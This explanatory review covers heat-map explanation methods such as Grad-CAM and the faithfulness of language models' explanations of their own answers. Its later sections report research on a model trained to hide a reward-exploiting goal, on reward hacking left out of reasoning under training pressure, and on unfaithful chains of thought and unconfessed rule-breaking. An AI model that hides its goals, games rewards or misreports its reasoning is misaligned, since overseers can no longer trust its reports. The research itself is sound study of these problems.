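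The result depends on the step that sets negative values to zero. With random weights, the sum of the weighted feature maps is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero. Replacing the negative sums with zero raises that average. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, but the VGG experiment shows that the problem persists after training.

HiResCAM scored exactly 0% on both sets of pictures because the gradients behind the block are zero. However, it makes the opposite error of leaving out pixels that can affect the output. Its map is blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only 24% is unable to affect the output. The pixels in between can still do so through the overlapping filters. Draelos and Carin's guarantee applies to cells of the feature maps, and each cell draws on a larger area of the photograph than the square it covers in the enlarged heat map.

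### Randomising the weights

A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses that knowledge. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until no trained weights were left. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new pictures. A method fails either test if its maps for the altered network are much the same as those for the normally trained one.

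Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed both tests because its maps changed. Guided Grad-CAM failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps from guided backpropagation, which supplies Guided Grad-CAM's fine detail, also stayed the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. A user of Guided Grad-CAM could therefore see a cat's stripes and whiskers clearly in the map even if the network had learned nothing about cats.

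Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using several measures of similarity, and Grad-CAM did not clearly pass on all of them. On the structural similarity index, which compares local brightness and contrast, its maps for the Inception network were among the least changed, close to those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are so smooth that two of them can look alike locally while marking different regions.

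Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of such checks depends on the pictures. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, such as a handwritten digit, a random network may respond mostly to the object. The correct map for the trained network also covers the object, so the two networks' maps can match even when the method is not at fault.

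Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network would differ from the map for a random one. In one task, each picture contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. They did not test Grad-CAM or Guided Grad-CAM. Their results weaken the case against guided backpropagation, but also suggest that the test is too easy to separate good methods from poor ones. Grad-CAM's results support this, since it passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests but still highlighted the animal in the unusable strip.

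### Variants since 2016

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers that develop or analyse such methods. Many variants keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps but calculate the weights differently. The table combines two tests of the best-known variants. The third column gives Taimeskhanov and colleagues' results for the joined photographs. For the last column, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised only the final layer of a brain-tumour classifier and calculated the rank correlation between the old and new maps, ignoring its sign, for 60 scans and five random draws. Lower is better in both columns.

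| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Heat in the unusable strip | Correlation after randomising the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7% | 0.330 |
| Grad-CAM++ | average of the positive gradients, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8% | 0.683 |
| XGrad-CAM | average gradient, counting positions with high values more | 23.8% | 0.487 |
| Score-CAM | class score when only the area marked by the feature map is visible | 19.9% | not tested |
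| Ablation-CAM | fall in the class score when the feature map is set to zero | 21.0% | not tested |
| Opti-CAM | search for the weights whose heat map, used as a mask, best preserves the class score | 32.7% | not tested |
| Eigen-CAM | main pattern shared by the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7% | 1.000 |
| LayerCAM | positive gradient at each position | not tested | 0.920 |
| HiResCAM | gradient at each position | 0% | 0.265 |

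Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. They run the network again for every feature map to measure its effect. They still apply one weight to the whole map, so they don't solve the problem of the unusable strip, and their scores are close to Grad-CAM's. The extra runs also take time. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' measurements, Score-CAM took about eight times as long as Grad-CAM.

The two tests detect different faults. LayerCAM would have scored 0% in the strip if Taimeskhanov and colleagues had applied it to the last convolutional layer, because it multiplies each value by a gradient that is zero in the strip. Yet randomizing the network's final layer hardly changed its maps. Eigen-CAM's correlation of 1.000 was inevitable, since it never uses the class score. HiResCAM did best on both tests among the methods in the table, but its correlation of 0.265 is not far from Grad-CAM's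 0.330. Even unrelated maps would average above zero, because the measure ignores the correlation's sign.

The variants have no overall ranking. Eshghi and colleagues found that researchers use different protocols to measure faithfulness, object location, robustness and compute use, and that many reported figures are not comparable.

### Where, but not what or why

Even an accurate map of the evidence leaves much of a decision unexplained. When VGG-16 classified an altered photograph of a cat and a dog as an airliner, Grad-CAM still located both animals, which Selvaraju and colleagues count as robustness. But those maps show the support for "tiger cat" and "boxer", neither of which the network chose.

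The map for "boxer" still covered the dog in the altered photograph, even though the network's scores had changed greatly. In the original photograph, "boxer" was more probable than "tiger cat". In the altered one, both probabilities were minute, but "tiger cat" was about 6,000 times as probable as "boxer". The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the score for "boxer" must have fallen by more than 8 relative to the score for "tiger cat".

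Selvaraju and colleagues made maps only for the animals that were really in the picture. To explain the wrong label, "airliner", they would have needed a map computed from that label's score. Such a map might have covered the cat's fur, for instance, but it would not have shown what pattern the altered pixels formed there.

Finer-CAM, one of the methods in Eshghi and colleagues' review, addresses the narrower question of why the network scored one class higher than a similar one. It does this by explaining the difference between the two scores. In the earlier network with pointed and floppy ears, Grad-CAM gives the top right a value of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". The map of the difference is zero there because that region supports both classes equally, so only the top left supports "cat" over "dog". This is closer to what people usually mean when they ask why the answer was "cat", but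 the map still shows only a location, and the viewer has to guess which property of it mattered.

### Heat maps against experts' outlines

A common test in medicine is whether the map points to the abnormality a specialist would mark. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026) compared Grad-CAM with radiologists on 520 findings in chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The hottest point of the map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of the findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

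The result varied greatly with the finding and the hospital. At the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, the DenseNet maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts, which take up a large part of the picture, but only 48.7% of all findings. At two hospitals in Vietnam they hit 32.7%. These figures are not directly comparable with those from Stanford, where the references were outlines instead of boxes.

DenseNet-121 normally ends in global average pooling, so averaging the gradients can't explain the misses. The map may be too coarse, or the network may rely on something outside the outline. The comparison with radiologists is also somewhat unfair because the network was trained to identify findings, not to locate them.

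Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues give a clear example of the resolution problem. Their network classified brain scans with 97.9% accuracy, but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the tumour in only 19.9% of 859 scans. For pituitary tumours, the hit rate was 1.3%, about what a random point would achieve, since these tumours cover 1.4% of the picture on average. On the 8-by-8 grid of the last convolutional layer, such a tumour takes up less than one cell. When the researchers added a 30-by-30 layer to their own method, its hit rate for these tumours rose from 7.3% to 27.7%.

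Size is only part of the explanation. Gliomas and meningiomas, two other types of tumour, covered similar areas on average, yet Grad-CAM hit 9.4% of the gliomas and 46.9% of the meningiomas. Gliomas have blurred edges and surrounding swelling. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may use these signs, which lie outside the outline. If it does, a map that faithfully showed what the network used would count as a miss.

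For this reason, Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should judge an explanation method by how well its maps overlap with outlines of objects. An unfaithful map can also score well on such a test. On the brain scans, LayerCAM hit 30.7% of the tumours, more than any other existing method in the comparison, although its maps hardly changed when the final layer was random. Draelos and Carin conclude that only a mathematical proof can establish faithfulness. An experiment can still disprove it, as the unusable-strip experiment did for Grad-CAM.

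Overlap with outlines is a fair test of a different claim, that a heat map can help a doctor find the abnormality. An earlier study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), used X-rays of pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. It compared several methods with the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, a single picture used for every patient. Grad-CAM did not locate the air significantly better than this average.

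### Blank and misplaced maps in a factory

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) checks Grad-CAM on wafer maps, small pictures that show which chips on a silicon disc are defective. The networks had to recognise the pattern of defects, such as a cluster in the centre or a ring at the edge. A ResNet and a DenseNet did equally well, both with an average accuracy of 90% across the nine classes.

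The networks' Grad-CAM heat maps were nearly useless for locating defects. The ResNet's map showed almost the same blob in the upper left corner for every class of wafer, and the DenseNet's blob was usually in a lower corner. The rank correlation between the heat and the defects was 0.04 for the ResNet and 0.02 for the DenseNet, both indistinguishable from zero. For one wafer with defects in the centre, the DenseNet's map was hottest in the lower left corner, even though occlusion showed that the network was sensitive to the centre.

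Some maps were almost blank. Jia and colleagues checked that the gradients were not zero and were computed from the right class score, so a simple programming error is unlikely. A blank map means the weighted sum of the feature maps is nowhere clearly positive. The network can still be confident in the class if every other class scores much lower.

The coarse grid may explain the blobs. The wafer pictures were only 64 by 64 pixels, and standard versions of both networks shrink each side of a picture by a factor of 32 before the last layer. That would leave a 2 by 2 grid, on which a heat map can show little more than which corner mattered most.

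Jia and colleagues also ran a deletion test, setting pixels to zero in order from hottest to coolest. They compared Grad-CAM with RISE, which covers the picture with 4,000 random masks and averages them, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. Like LIME, RISE needs only the network's outputs.

| Pictures | Network | Grad-CAM | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer maps | ResNet | 0.486 | 0.091 |
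| Wafer maps | DenseNet | 0.544 | 0.130 |
| Photographs of products | ResNet | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| Photographs of products | DenseNet | 0.671 | 0.938 |

Lower is again better, so RISE was far more faithful on the wafer maps, while Grad-CAM was more faithful on the photographs. The photographs came from MVTec AD, a collection of pictures of intact and damaged goods. They were larger than the wafer maps, at 256 by 256 pixels, and the networks had already been trained on ImageNet. Jia and colleagues tested only one training run of each network on the photographs, so they treat this part as exploratory.

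The wafer results also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, Grad-CAM's score for the ResNet worsened from 0.486 to 0.559, and the ranking of the networks changed. They did not repeat this check for RISE, whose masks also set pixels to zero, so part of its lead on the wafer maps may come from this similarity to the test. The fixed blobs do not depend on the deletion test, and anyone can look for them by comparing the heat maps of a few dozen inputs.

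## How a language model produces an explanation of its own answer

A language model writes its self-explanation as ordinary text, whereas separate programs calculate LIME and Grad-CAM explanations. How much that text can reveal depends partly on whether the model writes it before or after its answer.

### Answering first or explaining first

Let *x* be the question, *a* the answer and *e* the explanation. If the model answers first, the probability that it produces a particular answer and explanation is

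p(*a*, *e* | *x*) = p(*a* | *x*) × p(*e* | *x*, *a*)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the probability of the explanation given the question and the answer. If the model explains first, the probability is

p(*e*, *a* | *x*) = p(*e* | *x*) × p(*a* | *x*, *e*)

The order of generation determines whether the explanation *e* can be a cause of the answer *a*. A model that answers first has fixed *a* before it writes the first word of *e*, so the explanation cannot be a cause, but if the model explains first, it computes the answer from a text that already includes *e*, so the explanation can be one. The formulas alone don't establish this, because probability theory allows the joint probability of any pair to be factored in either order.

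Suppose a model labels the review of the boring film negative in 82% of runs and positive in the other 18%. Runs differ because the software usually picks tokens at random, according to their probabilities. A user who asks why will probably read that the writer liked how the film looked if the answer was "positive", or that the writer was bored if it was "negative". The review and the model's weights are the same in both cases, and only the sampled answer differs.

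Agarwal and colleagues reproduce a case in which a model judged whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. With the options in one order, it chose "plausible" and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose "implausible" and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take them. The model picked option B both times, and neither explanation mentions the letter.

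When a model writes its explanation before its label, the explanation can influence the label, but it may not. In the invented figures below, the model writes about the boredom in 70% of runs and about the visuals in 30%, then gives its label.

| Explanation written first | Share of runs | Chance of "negative" if the explanation matters | Chance of "negative" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the boredom | 70% | 98% | 82% |
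| About the visuals | 30% | 45% | 82% |
| All runs | 100% | 82% | 82% |

In the last column, p(*a* | *x*, *e*) is the same for every explanation, so the explanation has no effect on the answer even though it came first. Both versions of the model answer "negative" equally often. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the explanation, for instance by cutting it short or adding mistakes, and see whether the answer changes too.

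Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which asking for explanations made models less accurate. A user who includes the request in the original prompt may therefore get a different answer than the question alone would have produced. Asking after the model has answered avoids this problem, but then the explanation can't have contributed to the answer.

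### Requested explanations and chains of thought

A chain of thought also comes before the answer, but it mainly helps the model get the answer right. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes reasoning models as showing their working. A chain of thought may contain false starts and rough calculations, while a requested explanation is tidier and written for a reader. Agarwal and colleagues count both as self-explanations.

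A reasoning model can produce both for one question. With *c* for the chain of thought, the probability of the whole sequence is

p(*c* | *x*) × p(*a* | *x*, *c*) × p(*e* | *x*, *c*, *a*)

Here, only the chain of thought *c* can influence the answer, because the model writes the explanation *e* after answering. *e* may be little more than a summary of *c*. If the software deletes *c* before the user asks why, the model has to write *e* from the question and the answer alone, much as if it had never written any reasoning.

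How much the answer depends on the chain of thought also varies with the question's difficulty. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces the next one. For a long calculation, it usually has to write down intermediate results, and the answer then depends on at least some of that text. For an easy question, the model may have computed the answer before it writes any reasoning, and the chain of thought can then have as little effect on the answer as the explanation in the last column of the table.

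### What training rewards

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The loss that training reduces is

L = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

The loss depends only on the model's probabilities, so two models that assign the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they calculate them differently. For example, one model might add numbers by carrying while another uses an unusual method it has learned. If the training text describes addition by carrying, both models learn to write that description, even though it is true only of the first.

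Later stages of training don't close this gap. People who rate a model's responses see only the text, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that training on these ratings favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Developers also reward reasoning models for correct final answers, which favours reasoning that helps the model reach those answers, whether or not it accurately describes everything that influenced them.

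Training doesn't have to make explanations worse. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from successive points in its training. Their results suggest that its explanations became more faithful during the later stages, though the researchers don't know why.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations can be faithful, because the model generates them by the same process as its answers and has no access to information about that process. But most language models are transformers, a type of network in which the attention mechanism lets later tokens use intermediate results stored for every earlier token at every layer. The model can therefore draw on results from its work on the answer, as well as on the visible words, when it writes an explanation.

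This connection is limited because the stored results don't directly record which earlier words each step drew on. Also, when the model processes a later token, a result from a late layer can reach only the layers above it, which leaves few layers to turn it into words.

The model's weights may also connect its explanation to its answer. If the model's learned associations make age important to its assessment of a patient's risk, the same associations may make it more likely to mention age when it explains the assessment. A different model reading the same question and answer would have neither the first model's weights nor its stored results.

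### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

Researchers at Anthropic compared an explanation with the computation it was supposed to describe. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises how they traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. When the model added 36 and 59, it used parallel paths. One path estimated the sum at about 92. In another, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 favoured answers ending in 5. Together the paths produced 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

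The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which doesn't match how it computed the answer. Anthropic suggests this is because the model may learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

Another experiment supports the traced account. The same last-digit feature was active when the model completed a journal citation with the year 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the year changed to 1998, as expected.

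The model's explanation is partly right, since 6 + 9 does determine the last digit. Nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying a 1, though the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and could have missed that step. The explanation could predict most of the model's answers to other sums while misdescribing how the model computes them, as with the race-based imitation of Rudin's re-arrest model.

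The model had answered in one word before it explained, so the explanation could not have affected the sum. The same researchers also looked at reasoning written before an answer. In a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the tracing confirmed that it was. Another problem involved the cosine of 23,423 and was too hard for the model to compute directly. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation.

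The researchers then added a hint to the cosine problem, which required multiplying the cosine by 5. The prompt now included a user's claim to have worked out the answer as 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to a cosine of 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to get 4. The written 0.8 may well have contributed to the final answer, but it could still be misleading because it came from the user's claim and not from calculating a cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning consistently ended at the new one. Changing the suggestion in the square-root problem did not affect the result.

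These are single examples, and the researchers chose them because the tracing worked. Understanding one prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human effort, so nobody can yet use the method to check self-explanations routinely.

Other results from the same model show that its statements about itself can depend on its internal state. The model had no information about the name Michael Batkin, and it declined to answer when asked which sport he plays. Declining was its default response, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress that default. When the researchers activated some of those features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. The refusal was therefore connected to an internal signal of whether the model had the relevant information, and training the model to decline such questions had helped build that connection.

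The signal is imperfect because a familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model has the requested fact. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named one he had not written. Some of the same familiarity features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

### Testing for self-knowledge

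If a model has some special access to its own workings, it should describe itself better than another model with the same outside information could. Binder and colleagues (2025) tested this by training one model to predict properties of its own output, such as the second letter of the word it would produce in response to a prompt. They trained a second model to make the same predictions about the first, using records of the first model's behaviour.

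Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, even when the second was more capable overall. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly just under half the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly just under a third of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself shifted to match. But they couldn't reproduce this success on more complex tasks.

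This is evidence that a model can have information about itself that its past behaviour doesn't reveal to others. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because a model could make these predictions by internally working out its likely response and reading off the second letter, without any information about why it would give that response.

Mayne and colleagues applied the same idea to explanations. After a model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, they replaced its explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Other models then used the explanation to predict how the first model would answer similar questions. The figures show how much the explanations improved these predictions, as a share of the possible improvement.

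| Models | Own explanations | Another model's explanations | Advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In all five families, a model's own explanations were more useful than those from other models, even stronger ones. A reasoning model might gain this advantage by using its chain of thought, but Gemma 3 doesn't produce one and still had a small advantage. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection.

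The advantage of a model's own explanations is small, because other models' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the same benefit. An outsider could therefore supply most of the useful content. The remaining advantage could arise because the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation. If the same associations make a model give age a large role in its answer and mention age in its explanation, its explanations would be more informative than an outsider's even if the model never examined its own computation.

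Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) tested more directly whether a model can detect its own internal state. He recorded the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because he had chosen the concept, he knew what a correct report would be.

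Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. In the successful trials, it reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own text. Stronger injections tended to make its responses incoherent.

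In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's response and asked the model whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he had also added the matching concept to the model's internal activity before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. This suggests that the model's account depended partly on results stored before the word appeared, not only on the visible text. It also shows that such an account can be wrong, because Lindsey had inserted both the word and the apparent intention.

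### Training a model to report on itself

Since ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-reports, some researchers have rewarded them directly. To do this, they need cases where they know the correct report. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) created such cases by training GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices, such as between flats, using randomly chosen weights for features like size and price. The training data included the choices but never stated the weights.

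Even so, the models could describe the weights with some accuracy when asked. Further training on correct descriptions made the models more accurate, and the improvement carried over to other decisions. Another group trained models on measurements of how much each part of an input had influenced their outputs, which connects self-explanation to feature attribution.

Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a "confession", a report on whether it had complied with its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Because that average includes cases where the model did not misbehave, the share of misbehaviour that went unreported was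 higher.

A third approach uses a separate copy of the model to do the reporting. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained what they call activation oracles, which take a model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in words. Their method did best on three of the four tasks that required finding information hidden in a model. An activation oracle doesn't rely on the original model to report anything, but its answers are also generated text, so someone has to check them.

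All these methods depend on reports that researchers can check during training. A model that has learned to state the weights behind its choice of flat may be no better at explaining how it judged a legal argument, where nobody knows what the correct report would be. Plunkett and colleagues found encouraging transfer, but it was between fairly similar decisions.

### When training penalises what the model writes

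Training can also weaken the connection between a model's behaviour and its reports. Anthropic deliberately built a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, which score responses during training. One supposed bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The training penalised any mention of the biases, and the finished model tended not to reveal its goal when asked.

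The researchers could still detect the goal inside the model. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. In one case, suppressing such features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The fact that the model didn't mention its goal was therefore not evidence that the goal had stopped affecting its output.

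Google examined how such pressure affects what a model writes about its reward hacking, in which it gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The study used an existing training run in which the scoring took the model's written reasoning into account. If mentioning reward hacking lowers the score, a model can respond by doing it less or by leaving it out of its reasoning. Leaving it out also preserves the higher score that reward hacking brings.

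Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

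If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but a developer who tracked only the wording would have seen a 61% fall and might have concluded that the problem was going away.

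Google compared this run with a similar one scored without access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in the second run, which is good evidence that scoring the reasoning caused the fall in the first. The first run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

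## How self-explanations are tested, and the results

Most tests of self-explanations change part of the question or the written reasoning, then check whether the model's answers fit the explanation it gave.

### Planted cues

In a planted-cue test, researchers add a hint that points to a particular answer and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the model switches to the hinted answer, and the switch isn't just random variation, the hint influenced it and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. The score is the share of switches for which the explanation mentions the hint.

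Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. In one version, the correct option came first in every worked example in the prompt. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this pattern drew models towards wrong answers, and the models changed their explanations to fit those answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to chains of thought, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

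Failing this test is strong evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, because the researchers know that the hint changed the answer. Passing is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model that reports a conspicuous hint may still omit what influences its answers to ordinary questions.

Counting any mention of a cue as faithful can be too lenient, because a model may write that the user seems to favour an answer, then argue for that answer as though the user's view had played no part. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) therefore counts only reasoning that states an intention to follow the cue. The 15 models in the study stated this intention more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it was in a tool's output, and more often when the cue was explicit than when it was implied. The reasoning is therefore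 least informative about implied cues in a tool's output, which are also the cues users are least likely to know about.

Reasoning models may do better than other models on this test. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, were much more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. That comparison used only one kind of hint, which exploited the models' tendency to agree with the user.

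Mayne, Kang and colleagues object that planted cues affect newer models' answers less and less often, which leaves the test with few cases to score. The test can't score a model whose answers aren't affected by any cue, even if the model's explanations omit other influences on those answers.

### Interfering with the written reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. Agarwal and colleagues describe two versions of the test, one that cuts the reasoning short at various points and one that inserts mistakes into it. If the answer rarely changes, the model probably didn't need the written reasoning.

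The score is the area above a curve that plots how often the model gives the same answer with shortened reasoning as with the full reasoning. Suppose the answers match in 60% of cases with no reasoning, 80% with half of it and 100% with all of it. The average gap is 30 points over the first half and 10 over the second, so the area is 0.20. A score of zero means the reasoning made no difference to the answer.

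A high score shows that the answer depends on the text, but the text may still not show where its content came from, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the cosine problem. Another problem with the version with mistakes is that the model may treat an inserted error as a typo and ignore it (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*).

### Checking a model's claims by running it again

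Madsen and colleagues asked models for explanations that could be checked. A model had to list the words it needed to answer, black those words out itself, or make a small edit to the text that would flip its answer. In their example of an edit, a model that has rejected a CV changes the biology degree to one in computer science, and the explanation passes if the model then accepts the CV. The other two kinds of explanation pass if the model can no longer answer once the important words are gone.

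Each check ran in a new session, because an earlier request for the opposite answer could itself lead the model to give that answer. The models could also answer "unknown". Without that option, a model would have to guess a label for the blacked-out text, and the explanation would fail the check if the guess matched the model's original answer.

The tests covered five open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and no kind of explanation was reliable across all models and tasks. For film reviews, edits worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blacked-out text for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model's edits were faithful only for film reviews. Its word lists were faithful only when it judged whether one text implies another or answered simple questions about where people are.

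Madsen and colleagues also varied whether they asked what "you" or "a human" would answer. The results for Llama 2 hardly changed. The model may have relied on general knowledge about which words matter in a review rather than on knowledge of itself.

These tests excluded every case in which the model's original answer was wrong, so the results don't show how faithfully a model explains its mistakes, which are often the answers a user most wants explained.

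### Edits that flip the answer

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues repeated the edit test on ten open models. The table gives the share of edits that flipped the model's own answer when the researchers simply asked for a minimal edit. In the second task, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

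| Model | Parameters | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 92% | 95% |
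| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in model size adds about 12 percentage points, but the increase is far from steady. On film reviews, Llama 3 gained 36 points between 3 and 8 billion parameters and only 2 more between 8 and 70 billion. The smallest models may fail because they are poor at editing text, rather than because they misjudge what their answers depend on.

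The researchers also had models list the decisive words first and then change only those. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the resulting edits best matched the passages people had marked as important. But this method did not consistently raise the flip rate, so it made the explanations more plausible without making them reliably more faithful.

A flipped answer is not very informative if the edit is large. Changing the review of the boring film to "The movie was a masterpiece" would almost certainly flip the answer, whatever the model had relied on. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how much larger each edit was than necessary.

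The researchers used small tables that contained every possible combination of a few features. One table listed 1,920 imaginary people, each with an age and a level of education, and the model had to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. By running the model on every row, the researchers found the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

They measured the distance between the original and edited inputs as the change in each feature divided by that feature's range, averaged over the features. Suppose a model answers no for a 30-year-old but would have answered yes at 34. Ages run from 17 to 96, so four years is about 5% of the range. Education, the other feature, stays the same, so the average is 0.025. If the model changes the age to 50 instead, the distance is 0.127, so the edit overshoots by about 0.10.

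When the researchers asked for an edit without requiring it to be small, the seven models' edits to the income data flipped the answer 97% of the time on average. Edits by OpenAI's o3 flipped the answer every time on all three datasets, but they overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house in the data in 46% of cases, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. An edit that large shows only that the model classifies a very large house as expensive.

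When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient edit, the average success rate on the income dataset fell to 36% because most edits were now too small. Across all three datasets, the models found an exact minimum about 15% of the time.

Poor arithmetic can't explain this, because o3 made no errors in 1,000 tests of comparing distances. Unstable answers can't either, because 91% of Llama 3.3's failed edits on the income question failed under every one of 50 rewordings. In a sample of 30 reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the edited question. Telling it to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

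These results are consistent with the high flip rates for large models in the table. Replacing "dull" with "gripping" in a film review is a small edit that would change almost any classifier's prediction, but finding the exact age at which a model's prediction changes requires information about that particular model.

### Changing one concept at a time

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested ordinary written explanations, which don't have to make a checkable claim. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified nurse from a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal qualities but never gender.

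To apply this idea more widely, they have a second language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept removed or changed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The effect of a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

Σ_y p_changed(*y*) × ln(p_changed(*y*) / p_original(*y*))

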